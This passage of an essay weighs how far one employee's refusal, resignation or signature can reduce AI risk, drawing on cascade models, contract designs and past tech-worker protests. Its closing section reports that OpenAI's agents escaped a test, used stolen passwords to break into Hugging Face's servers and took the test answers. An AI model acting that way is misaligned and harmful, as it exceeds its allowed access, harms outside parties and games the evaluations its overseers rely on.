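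The simplest adjustment, used earlier for the employee's signature, is to multiply the expected value by 2q − 1, where q is the probability that the work helps rather than harms. In one model, the research organisation Rethink Priorities assumes by default that a small alignment project has a 96.4% chance of no effect, and that any effect it does have is 70% likely to be good. If q is 70%, an average newcomer's 6 microdooms become 2.4, and if q is 55%, they become 0.6.

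A reader of the student's post thought that understanding what had gone wrong before was more important than adjusting the inputs. On this view, people should be able to explain how past safety work did harm, and how theirs will avoid it, before they start a career in AI safety. This seems right, because a newcomer can't change whether the risk of catastrophe is 5% or 25%, but researchers partly control q. They can choose projects that would be of little use for making products more capable, and they can report failures as prominently as successes.

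### High risk does not mean a high chance of helping

People sometimes dismiss AI safety as a Pascal's mugging. A common reply is that the probability of an AI catastrophe, often called p(doom), isn't small. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley, 2026) shows why this reply fails. Suppose God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but that is no reason to hand over your wallet, since the stranger almost certainly has no power over the coin.

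The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose the risk is 90% because the problem is nearly hopeless, and doubling the field would remove only 0.1% of that risk. One more person in a field of 3,000 would then remove 0.4 microdooms, if nobody else would have done the work. If the risk were only 5% but doubling the field removed 5% of it, that person would remove 1.2 microdooms. A higher risk makes joining more valuable only if the risk is still about as easy to reduce.

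One commenter replied that people usually mention the high risk when discussing what governments should do. Governments could plausibly reduce that risk a great deal, so citing it works in that debate, as Thornley accepts. Thornley also thinks that an individual's chance of averting catastrophe is high enough for AI safety not to be a mugging, because most people are at most about four introductions away from a president or the head of a lab. But the same is true of everyone lobbying for the opposite policy, so this shows only that a person's chance is far better than the stranger's.

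Another commenter makes a stronger argument. If 10,000 people each remove one microdoom, together they cut the risk by one percentage point. As with the employees' letter, none of that reduction would happen if each person dismissed their own contribution as too small.

People also act on chances this small in ordinary life. *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian* puts the risk that an engine failure causes a fatal crash at less than one in a million flights, yet pilots train for engine failures, and passengers are glad they do. One microdoom is also about 60 times the chance that an average American voter decides a presidential election. So a one-in-a-million chance is not too small to act on. But airlines know from millions of flights how often engines fail and which precautions help, whereas someone joining a safety team can't check whether their chance is one in a million or one in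 a billion.

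## How can one person's act bring in others?

When one engineer refused to work on the reckless training run, the number of further refusals needed to stop it fell from 101 to 100. That count leaves out the refusal's effect on the other engineers. A second engineer might refuse because the first did, and a third because two had, until the run stopped. In a cascade like this, each person who acts makes others more likely to act. The first refusal could therefore matter far more than just one of the 101 needed. It could also bring in nobody, and the engineer who makes it may have no way of telling which will happen.

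### A hundred people in a square

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1, one of 2, and so on up to 99. The person at 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person at 1, the two of them bring in the person at 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined.

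If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends with one person. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them, though the two crowds are almost identical.

Breaking the window made a difference of 100 rioters in the first crowd and one in the second, though the person did the same thing both times. An employee therefore can't conclude from one failed protest that colleagues disagreed with it. One extra volunteer would have brought everyone in the second crowd into the riot. Two rioters would have brought in both people with a threshold of 2, those four would have brought in the people at 3 and 4, and so on. Going second can also matter almost as much as going first.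 If the person at 1 had left the original crowd, the riot would have lost 99 people.

If r is the share of people acting now, the share acting next is F(r), the share whose personal threshold is r or lower. The process stops when F(r) = r.

Granovetter applied this rule to thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25. When the thresholds are fairly close together, no more than about six people end up rioting. Once their standard deviation, a measure of spread, passes roughly 12.2, the final number jumps to nearly 100. The average threshold hasn't changed, but enough people now have low thresholds to keep the riot growing past its first few members. Two labs whose staff are equally worried on average could therefore respond very differently to the same refusal.

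People also pay more attention to some colleagues than to others. Suppose 48 out of 100 people have joined, and someone with a threshold of 50% has not. Of her 20 friends in the group, 15 have joined. If she gives friends twice the weight of strangers, she counts 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. Thresholds also depend on what people stand to lose. Granovetter expects teachers without tenure to wait for more strikers than teachers with tenure, and an engineer on a work visa would presumably wait longer than a citizen.

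In Granovetter's model, people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated people who sometimes join too early or hang back, with an average error rate of 3%. They drew thresholds for groups of 100 from Granovetter's bell curve, set at the point where the jump occurs. Without errors, a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. With errors, practically all of the groups reached it within 25 rounds, because someone eventually joined early and closed the gap in thresholds. In groups of ten, errors helped much less, and the results stayed hard to predict.

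A missing second person may therefore be a lasting obstacle in a team of ten but a temporary one in a company of a thousand. However, the simulation lets everyone reconsider round after round, while lab staff may have only a few days before a release. An employee who is fired after the first round also can't take part in later ones.

### Opinions that people keep to themselves

Nobody can see other people's thresholds, and people may hide their views. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argues that this is why some revolutions surprise even their leaders. People who dislike a government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, because speaking out brings punishment. But hiding it compromises their integrity, and this weighs most on those with the strongest objections. As the opposition appears to grow, siding with it becomes safer, and these people switch first. Their switching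 makes the opposition look larger still, which brings in people with milder objections.

In September 1977, a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure. His monarchy ended 16 months later. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates as late as the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran explains the Shah's fall and the 1989 collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe in the same way. He argues that citizens kept their hostility to these governments private, which helped make the governments look invincible.

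A lab where nobody objects in meetings could likewise contain many people who would object if others did. The private doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI employees voiced to journalists in 2026 suggest that some worry is hidden. Still, satisfied staff would also stay silent, and Kuran's theory gives no way to tell the two cases apart in advance. An anonymous survey can show which is true, and it would require a much smaller sacrifice from an employee than resigning to find out.

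### Copying other people's conclusions

People may also follow others because they think the others know something. *Information Cascades*, by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, defines an information cascade as a situation in which people who have seen what others did take the same action regardless of their own information.

Suppose ten reviewers decide in turn whether a model is safe to release, starting with no view either way. Each runs a private check that gives the right answer two times in three, and sees the earlier verdicts but not the results behind them. The first two approve. The third reviewer's check finds a problem, but she infers from the two approvals that the earlier checks found none. The evidence is two to one against her result, so she approves as well. Every later reviewer is in the same position, so all ten approvals rest on the first two checks. If the model is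 unsafe, there is a 1 in 9 chance that both of those checks miss the problem.

The third reviewer could have helped the others by telling them what her check found. So little evidence supports the consensus that one thorough test might overturn it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) lists this fragility among the main effects of learning from other people's actions. An employee who publishes a test result is therefore likely to change more minds than one who only votes no.

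For the same reason, people should be cautious about protests. A letter with a thousand signatures may reflect the judgment of all thousand signers, or of only two people whom the other 998 trusted.

### What one or two allies can do

Experiments show that having a single ally can make it much easier to dissent. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked volunteers to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each volunteer answered aloud in a group whose other members secretly worked for Asch. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer. The volunteers went along with them about 37% of the time, although people answering alone almost never made a mistake. When one other member of the group answered correctly, the volunteers made only about a quarter as many errors. If this ally joined the majority partway through, the errors returned.

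Asch's result should apply fairly well to a meeting where everyone can see that the lab has skipped a required test, but nobody has mentioned it. It applies less well to the question of whether a model might cause a catastrophe, because the answer isn't plainly visible. Asch's volunteers also risked only embarrassment in front of strangers.

In Stanley Milgram's experiments, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person stronger and stronger electric shocks, which were fake. In the standard version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts. In a version Milgram published in 1965, two actors posing as volunteers sat alongside the real one. One refused to continue after 150 volts and the other after 210. Only 4 of 40 real volunteers then continued to 450 volts.

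The two refusals showed the volunteers that they could stop and that nothing much happened to people who did. A company might dismiss the first two refusers in front of everyone, which would show their colleagues that refusing is punished. Milgram ran another version that is closer to work at an AI lab, in which a fellow participant gave the shocks and the volunteer only did a supporting task. In that version, 37 of 40 volunteers stayed to the end. Engineers whose task seems harmless may need more than two examples before they refuse it.

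Damon Centola and colleagues (2018) studied how many committed people it takes to change a convention. They put people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. Pairs of members saw a picture of a face and earned money if they both gave it the same name. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added a minority who always used a different one. Minorities of less than 25% won over an average of about 6% of the others, while minorities of about 25% or more won over at least 72%. In one case, a single person made the difference between a minority failing and succeeding.

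The participants didn't care which name won and only wanted to match their partners. The experiment is therefore a better guide to a team's habits, such as whether its reports start with a model's failures, than to decisions where people have strong views or a lot of money at stake. The 25% figure isn't universal either, since in the researchers' model it changes with how many past rounds people remember. If it did hold at work, two people could change the habits of a team of eight, but changing those of a 4,000-person company would take a thousand.

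### When departures lead to more departures

Resignations can spread even among people who have no moral objection to the work. *Worker Runs* (Hoffmann and Vladimirov, 2025) models a firm whose skilled workers are hard to replace and take part of their pay in shares or bonuses. Each departure makes the firm less likely to succeed, which lowers the value of that pay and gives the remaining workers a reason to leave too. The paper's example is Credit Suisse in 2021, after the collapse of two financial firms had reduced the bank's profits. Bankers who had nothing to do with the losses left in large numbers because nobody wanted to be the last one there.

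Suppose, with invented figures, that ten researchers each hold shares worth $2 million if everyone stays and $150,000 less for each colleague who leaves. Each has an outside offer worth $1.2 million. If all ten stay, nobody wants to go. But a researcher who expects the other nine to leave would have only $650,000 in shares if she stayed, so she leaves too. Hoffmann and Vladimirov's 2022 working paper shows that both outcomes are stable whenever the outside offer lies between what a worker gets if everyone stays and what she gets if she stays alone. In this example, five departures would leave the shares worth $1.25 million and the others would stay, but a sixth would cut the value to $1.1 million and the rest would go.

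In the full model, each worker has slightly different information about the firm's prospects, and a worker on the borderline between staying and leaving treats every possible number of stayers as equally likely. For the ten researchers, the shares are then worth $1.325 million on average, so an offer of $1.2 million wouldn't start a run but an offer of $1.4 million would, even though each would have had $2 million if all ten had stayed.

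Firms can make runs less likely by paying workers in shares that they forfeit if they leave early. Suppose a company has 100 shares and promises 50 new ones to each of two workers who stay long enough. If both stay, each owns 50 of 200 shares, or 25%. If one leaves, the other owns 50 of 150, or 33%. The remaining worker's stake would then fall in value only if the company lost more than a quarter of its value.

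Ordinary resignations seem to spread only a little. Hoffmann and Vladimirov cite an industry study of more than 10 million workers, in which a first resignation in a team was associated with a 9% higher probability of further ones. Even if that meant nine extra resignations for every hundred, and each of those had the same effect, a hundred people leaving would lead to only about ten more resignations. Some of those ten people would have left anyway, since teammates share a manager and hear the same bad news. The effect was two to three times larger in small teams. Someone who resigns from a lab therefore has little reason to expect others to follow, though the average could combine a few resignations that led to many more with many that led to none.

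A wave of resignations at one lab may simply move its researchers to a rival. It might also start among the safety staff, which would leave the company just as able to train models but with fewer people checking them. Employees with shares can also threaten to leave in order to keep capabilities work going, since stopping it would make their shares less valuable. The best-known mass threat to leave a frontier lab was the OpenAI staff letter of November 2023, in which employees called on the board to bring back the chief executive it had just dismissed.

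### Promises that bind only if others make them

A cascade depends on who happens to act first and whether anyone is ready to act next. An assurance contract removes the dependence on order. Each person promises to contribute, but only has to do so if enough others make the same promise. Crowdfunding sites that refund backers when a project misses its target use the same idea. Everyone in Granovetter's second crowd would keep a promise to join if the other 99 did, so it would no longer matter that nobody has a threshold of 1.

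People may not bother to sign an assurance contract if they expect it to fail. In 1998, the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract, which pays signers a bonus if it fails. Suppose a project costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. An organiser offers to carry it out if all ten pay $80. If anyone declines, the organiser refunds those who paid and gives each of them $5. Each person then does better by paying, whatever the others do. If someone else declines, a person who pays gains $5. If the other nine pay, the tenth gains $20 by paying and nothing by declining, because the project would then fail.

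The argument works because the project needs all ten payments. If 15 people would benefit and any ten payments were enough, someone who expected ten others to pay would do better to keep the $80.

One suggestion was to offer a contract of this kind to engineers at the main labs. If 90% of the engineers at each lab signed by the end of 2024, all the signers would quit. Otherwise, each would receive $500. But an engineer who was sure the contract would fail could sign just for the money, with no intention of quitting, so the bonus would make the number of signatures a worse guide to how many people would actually leave. The sum is also trivial compared with the shares an engineer would give up if the contract succeeded.

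### Keeping the names secret until there are enough

An employee may be more afraid of being one of only a few signers than of speaking out. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) proposes a contract in which an administrator holds signatures privately and publishes all the names at once if a set number of people sign. If too few sign, nobody else learns who did.

Cashman gives an example in which 20% of the eligible people will speak out whatever happens, and the contract publishes the names if 70% sign. Suppose the harm from retaliation is 1 for someone who is practically alone and falls steadily to zero if everyone takes part. An undecided person treats every turnout from 20% to 100% as equally likely. Signing also takes effort, which counts as a harm of 0.06 whether or not the names are published.

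| | Speaking openly | Signing the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the name becomes public | 100% | 37.5% |
| Average harm from retaliation if it does | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Cost of signing, divided by the chance of publication | none | 0.16 |
| How much a person must value speaking out to take part | 0.40 | 0.31 |

The contract therefore brings in people who value speaking out at between 0.31 and 0.40. If the burden of signing were more than about 0.09, the contract would add no one.

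The advantage also depends heavily on trust in the administrator. If the administrator leaked the list, a signer would face retaliation protected only by the 20%, and would gain nothing. By Cashman's formula, about a 4% chance of such a leak would make the contract no better than speaking openly. Lab employees would have good reason to insist on an outside lawyer, or on encryption that prevents any one person from reading the list.

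Cashman's argument also requires retaliation to get weaker as the group grows. The contract can only enlarge an existing group, so there must be a core of committed people who, in favourable circumstances, could reach the required number by themselves. Without that core, no single undecided person in the model can expect to affect publication, so signing has a downside and no benefit.

Cashman thinks such a contract might have been useful at the American bank Wells Fargo, among other places. Under pressure to meet sales targets, employees there opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The bank's independent investigation documented the pressure, internal complaints and dismissals. Cashman says this shows that retaliation was a problem, but that applying the model would also require evidence that a larger group would have been safer. No one used the contract there, so the case only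 illustrates the idea. The model doesn't fit cases in which one report is enough. The employee who saw the skipped safety test may be in such a case, and waiting for colleagues to sign would then only delay the warning.

### A pledge to stop capabilities work

Under a conditional pledge proposed in May 2026, researchers would promise to stop capabilities work for at least K months if at least N people at every frontier lab made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety projects. The labs included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. A survey would first ask researchers what terms they might accept. A website would then show how many people had signed at each lab, without naming the labs.

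Requiring every lab to take part addresses a common argument for carrying on, that stopping would only help a less careful competitor, but it also makes the pledge much harder to trigger. If each of the seven labs had an independent 70% chance of reaching N, the chance that all seven did would be 0.7^7, or about 8%. If only three labs were required, the chance would be 34%, but the other four could carry on. One reader of the proposal estimated that the less trustworthy labs were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long stoppage without them would give them time to catch up.

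The organisers would have to confirm that signers worked at the labs, but the proposal gives no risk-free way to check a work email address. Signers who moved to another company would need to withdraw their pledges. The public count would help signers prepare, but it would also let employers see that a campaign was under way, whereas Cashman's ideal contract hides even a failed attempt.

Signers could also lose a great deal. A researcher in the United States on an H-1B work visa who loses a job has 60 days to find a new sponsor. Many others would lose shares they don't yet fully own. Researchers in China might face consequences from the government as well as from their employers. Requiring a minimum number of signers doesn't remove these risks, and a large group is safer only if dismissing everyone in it would harm the company too much.

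Signers may also break their promise. The Free State Project asked libertarians to pledge to move to New Hampshire once 20,000 people had made the same pledge. It reached that number in 2016, but by 2022 only about 6,000 had moved. If a third of signers kept their word and a stoppage needed 100 people at each lab, N would have to be 300.

The proposal's author thinks that even a pledge that never triggered could help, by showing governments that many researchers were worried or that the industry wouldn't restrain itself. But it could easily have the opposite effect. If 40 people signed at a lab with thousands of employees, its managers could cite that number as proof that hardly anyone was concerned, although many might not have signed because they expected the pledge to fail. A private survey avoids most of this risk, so it makes sense to start with one.

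The AI pledge was partly inspired by synthetic biologists who voluntarily stopped working towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Their decision shows that researchers will sometimes abandon a field they helped to start, but these biologists weren't working on products that already earned their employers billions of dollars. The pledge was only a proposal, and its author was looking for someone else to run it.

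### A union, or something like one

Another proposal is for lab researchers to form a union. If one researcher threatened to quit because the lab broke the safety promises that led them to join, the threat would have little influence, but a union could make it on behalf of hundreds.

American labour law makes it difficult for AI workers to act together. Employers have to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but generally not over business strategy, which probably includes most decisions about which models to train. The law also excludes supervisors from its protections, although leading a research team doesn't automatically make someone a supervisor. If workers strike over pay or conditions, the company can hire permanent replacements, and the strikers are then entitled only to be considered for later openings.

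The proposal therefore suggested a shared contract instead, under which employees would agree to resign together if the company crossed certain red lines. An outside organisation would hold the signatures, tell the company how many there were, and perhaps judge whether it had crossed a line. Universities and non-profit research organisations are exempt from the annual cap on H-1B visas, so they could offer jobs to signers on visas, but the jobs would have to be real.

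The red lines are the hardest part to write. Few people would give up millions of dollars over a minor breach, so managers wouldn't believe a threat to resign over one. If only an obvious emergency would cross the line, the resignations might come too late. Managers would also look for ways to keep making their models more capable without technically crossing the lines. Employees can resign only once, and after that they have no bargaining power inside the company.

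A union contract avoids that last problem because union members stay at the company. The contract can protect them from dismissal without good cause, preserve their shares during a strike and provide a strike fund. These are ordinary subjects of bargaining, and they would leave members with less to lose by refusing dangerous work, even if the union never had a say in which models the company trained. The proposal's author became more hopeful about a union after a critic set out the legal position in more detail.

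Staff at Google DeepMind in London began a union drive in May 2026, and some had considered "research strikes". This is the closest any of these ideas has come to being tried at a frontier lab, though the dispute was about military contracts rather than the pace of capabilities work.

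## What have technology employees' letters and protests achieved?

Staff at large technology companies have campaigned against their employers' decisions since well before anyone proposed an AI pledge. Most have used petitions and walkouts, which are much less risky for employees than a promise to stop work. The table compares the best-known campaigns from 2018 to 2025. The percentages are rough and are based on each company's entire workforce, including Amazon's warehouse workers.

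| Campaign | Demand | Staff taking part | Employer's response | Did the work move? | Did the concession last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | End a drone contract and never build weapons | Over 4,000 (5%) | Let the contract lapse and published a weapons pledge | Yes, to Palantir and others | Until February 2025 |
| Dragonfly, Google, 2018 | A say over a censored search engine for China, later its cancellation | About 1,400 (under 2%) | Ended the project | No, Chinese companies already offered censored search | Yes |
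| Army headset, Microsoft, 2019 | Cancel the contract | Over 100 (0.1%) | Refused | Not because of the protest | No concession |
| Climate, Amazon, 2019 | A company-wide plan to cut emissions | About 8,700 (just over 1%) | Promised net-zero emissions by 2040 | Doesn't apply | The promise stands, but emissions rose |
| Altman's dismissal, OpenAI, 2023 | Bring back the chief executive and replace the board | Over 700 of 770 (over 90%) | Brought him back within five days | Doesn't apply | Yes |
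| Israeli cloud contract, Google, 2024 | End the contract | Dozens at sit-ins (under 0.1%) | Dismissed about 50 people | No | No concession |
| Israeli military contracts, Microsoft, 2024–25 | End the contracts | Over 1,000 (under 1%) | Dismissed protesters, then cut off some services to one unit | Reportedly to Amazon | Microsoft had not reversed it by the end of 2025 |

A company that gives way after a protest may have had other reasons, so the table can't show by itself which campaigns worked.

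### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

The US Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 to use software to identify people and vehicles in drone footage, which analysts had been doing by eye. In March 2018, the news site Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping. Employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract and promise that the company would never build warfare technology. About 3,100 people had signed when the New York Times published the letter in April, and the total later passed 4,000. About a dozen employees resigned.

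On 1 June, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later, Pichai published a set of AI principles that listed things Google would not do, including building weapons. In October, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so it might not have won anyway.

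Nine Google engineers may have had as much influence as the 4,000 people who signed the petition. Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that the nine, who worked in the company's cloud division, had refused to build an "air gap", which keeps a customer's data on physically separate machines. Google needed one to win the most sensitive military work. A senior executive responded by postponing the project. The refusal would have been much weaker if any one of the nine had agreed to build the air gap, whereas nobody would have noticed one fewer name on the petition.

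Neither group stopped the military from getting what it wanted. Palantir and other companies took over the Maven work, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on one of Palantir's Maven contracts to about $1.3 billion. Google eventually built an air-gapped cloud and now sells it to governments. The protesters may have delayed both projects. They also kept their own company out of Maven, which matters on the complicity view even if another company supplies the software.

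The weapons pledge lasted six years and eight months. In February 2025, Google published new principles without the list of things the company would not do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. He later told an interviewer that the company's principles had not changed, because the fundamental one had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. A company can always conclude that they do, especially when a contract is large. The old list had been useful because it ruled out certain work regardless of how the company weighed benefits against harms.

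One effect of the protest lasted longer than the pledge. In March 2026, the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after employees objected. People who signed the Maven letter could hardly have predicted that their protest would still concern Pentagon officials eight years later.

### The letter that reversed a dismissal

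On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned in protest. By Monday morning, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered both men jobs. OpenAI's employees then wrote to the board that they might leave for Microsoft too unless it reinstated both men and its members all resigned. They said Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for all of them.

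About 500 of the 770 employees signed at first, and the number soon passed 700. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four remaining directors left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed, so the staff didn't get everything they had asked for.

Once 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed, one more signature added almost nothing, because losing 701 people would hurt the company about as much as losing 700. Ilya Sutskever's signature probably mattered most. He was OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its four directors, and he had voted to dismiss Altman, so his signature meant that a quarter of the board no longer supported the dismissal.

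Signing was also unusually safe. Most of the senior managers signed, and Microsoft's offer meant that employees who had to leave would still have a salary. Staying without Altman looked riskier, because it might have ended a planned sale of employees' shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. This is close to Hoffmann and Vladimirov's model of a worker run, in which each person's shares lose value as colleagues leave. The board never found out how many employees would have left. Employees later told Business Insider that hardly anyone wanted to work for Microsoft and that some had felt pressure to sign.

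The 2023 letter from OpenAI's staff shows that a frontier lab can't survive losing nearly all its employees. It doesn't show that staff can make a lab do whatever they want, as people sometimes claim, because the managers, the largest investor and most employees wanted the chief executive back, and only the board opposed his return. In restoring him, the staff also overruled the one body with the power to restrain him. An engineer who wants OpenAI to make less money would have to organise colleagues against all the people who supported the letter.

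### Partial successes and refusals

Dragonfly was Google's plan for a search app that would hide results the Chinese government disliked. After the Intercept revealed it in August 2018, about 1,400 employees signed a letter asking for more openness and a say in ethical decisions. Hundreds later called publicly for Google to cancel the project. A Google executive told US senators in July 2019 that the company had ended it.

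Mike Pence, then the US vice-president, had also called on Google to stop the project. The Intercept reported that a complaint by Google's own privacy staff seriously damaged it too. Without the usual privacy review, engineers had been studying searches that people in China made on a website Google owned. After the privacy team objected, the engineers lost access to the data they were using to build the app. A few people whose job was to review the project may have slowed it more than the 1,400 signers did.

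Amazon's climate campaign is a clearer case of staff influencing the timing of a decision. In April 2019, employees began signing a letter asking Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, for a company-wide climate plan. Shareholders rejected a similar proposal the following month. Over a thousand employees then pledged to walk out on 20 September. The day before the planned walkout, Bezos announced a plan to reach net-zero emissions by 2040. This was weaker than what the organisers had wanted, which was zero emissions by 2030 and an end to Amazon's special services for oil companies. Amazon dismissed two of the campaign's leaders in 2020. By 2024, its emissions were about a third higher than in 2019.

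In February 2019, over 100 Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel a $479 million contract to adapt its HoloLens headset for soldiers. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, refused within days, saying that Microsoft would not withhold technology from the institutions of elected governments. Two years later, the US Army agreed to buy up to $22 billion worth of headsets. Faults in the headset did far more to delay the programme than the letter had. Soldiers who tested the headset complained of headaches and nausea, and the defence company Anduril took over the programme in 2025.

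The protests over Israel were more confrontational. In April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and California over a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon have with the Israeli government. Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract. A group at Microsoft organised vigils, interrupted the company's anniversary event and occupied its president's office. Microsoft fired several of the group's members.

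In September 2025, Microsoft stopped providing some storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian and its partners had reported the month before that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's president credited the reporting rather than the protests, but the company had just dismissed protesters and so had a reason not to credit them. The Guardian also reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon, so Microsoft's decision probably didn't stop it from storing the calls.

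### What gave employees leverage?

The share of staff who took part explains why OpenAI gave in, but it explains few of the other outcomes. In May 2024, nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees, about 5% of the lab, signed a letter asking it to end military contracts. Time reported in August that they had received no meaningful response. About the same share of Google's workforce had signed the Maven letter in 2018, and they got nearly everything they asked for.

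The difference in the contracts' value seems to explain more. Google said Maven was worth $9 million. Leaked emails showed executives hoping it would grow to $250 million a year, but even that would have been less than 0.25% of the company's revenue. The Army headset contract was potentially worth thousands of times Google's $9 million figure, and even half of the $1.2 billion Israeli contract would be worth more than 60 times that figure.

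A simple model puts numbers on this. Suppose a company gives way when the staff it expects to lose would cost it more than the concession. If n people sign, each leaves with probability p if the company refuses, and each departure costs c, the expected loss is

n × p × c.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each signer has a 1% chance of leaving (p) and that each departure would cost the company $500,000 (c). Google's expected loss from 4,000 signers is then $20 million, more than the $9 million contract. Microsoft's expected loss from its 100 signers is $500,000, against a contract worth $479 million. Each ordinary signer adds $5,000 to the expected loss. A researcher with a 10% chance of leaving, whose departure would cost $50 million, adds $5 million, as much as a thousand ordinary signers.

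In this model, one more signature rarely changes the outcome, but a person who is hard to replace or likely to leave can still add a great deal. The model also explains why managers' support matters so much. Managers decide what a concession would cost the company, and they can remove the risk of signing. Without that risk, signatures are easier to collect but are weaker evidence that the signers would leave.

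The model leaves out some things companies care about, such as their reputation with customers and new recruits. A company may also refuse a demand it could easily meet, to discourage the next campaign. These cases are also a biased sample, since journalists hear about public fights more often than about quiet objections. In February 2026, for example, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially blamed a lack of resources, but Bloomberg found records of an internal ethics review. If those records had stayed private, nobody outside Google would have known that the reviewers had any influence.

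### The Pentagon's terms

In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's contract ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the company refused to drop those limits. The Pentagon then labelled it a "supply chain risk", which can drive away customers who also work for the military.

According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed a statement titled "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their employers to resist the same pressure. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. It said the deal protected the same limits, though some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Google followed with its own Pentagon deal in April.

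The research scientist who tried to stop Google's deal thought the company could easily ignore petitions, or even the resignations of a hundred ordinary engineers. He thought ten people who were hard to replace might be enough, or perhaps even one. He settled on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who in 2018 had signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to block any deal without limits.

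He chose not to rely on a large group of senior staff. If several of them threatened to leave, he reasoned, the company could offer each a retention bonus of many millions. Once a few had accepted, the rest wouldn't know who was still committed, and the threat would fail. Relying on one person avoids this problem, but the plan fails if that person decides not to act.

The scientist also wrote a 25-page proposal, so that Dean would have something specific to ask for. Under it, Google's AI would not select and attack targets without human control over each attack, or turn bulk data into profiles of people who were not under investigation. A panel of seven senior staff would review military contracts. Executives could overrule the panel but would have to disclose this to the company's AI staff once a year. Hassabis told the scientist to have two senior policy people evaluate the proposal. They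 passed him to members of their teams, who told him a reply would take months.

Google signed before then. Its contract allows "any lawful government purpose". It also says the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto the government's lawful decisions. Over 600 employees had signed a last-minute letter against classified work. The scientist resigned, and he knows of only one other person who left over the deal.

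The campaign did have one visible effect. In March, 18 Google and OpenAI employees, including Dean, a famous executive, signed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The scientist had recruited Dean and nearly half of the signers from Google DeepMind. The New York Times reported that the brief added to officials' doubts about whether Google would be a dependable supplier. The open letter apparently didn't worry the Pentagon in this way, though nearly a thousand people had signed it. The brief may have slowed the deal, but it didn't prevent it or improve its terms.

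This is one participant's account, and he admits that readers can't check what he says about private conversations. He also doesn't know whether Dean objected in private. The contract contains no binding limits, so he infers that Dean never threatened to resign, but Dean might have made the threat and failed. Google lost a small contract when it refused the Pentagon in 2018. Refusing in 2026 could have brought the kind of retaliation that Anthropic was fighting in court, and Google might have accepted losing its chief scientist to avoid that.

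Anthropic's executives did accept the cost of refusing, which kept the company's own limits in place. But the Pentagon then made agreements with Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and four other companies, just as the military had found other suppliers for Maven.

### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, is the largest public statement by frontier lab employees so far. In it, the employees warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that the results could develop faster than anyone could understand or control them. They asked the US government to back an international effort to create the governance and technical "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they made no commitments of their own.

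The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nolan reports that two of OpenAI's models found a previously unknown flaw that gave them access to the internet. They then used stolen passwords and other weaknesses to reach Hugging Face's servers and take the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

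The breach seems to have persuaded many people to sign, but it can't be the whole explanation. A week is very little time for staff at rival companies to agree on a text, so the organisers had probably begun earlier. Axios notes that on 4 June Anthropic itself had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development.

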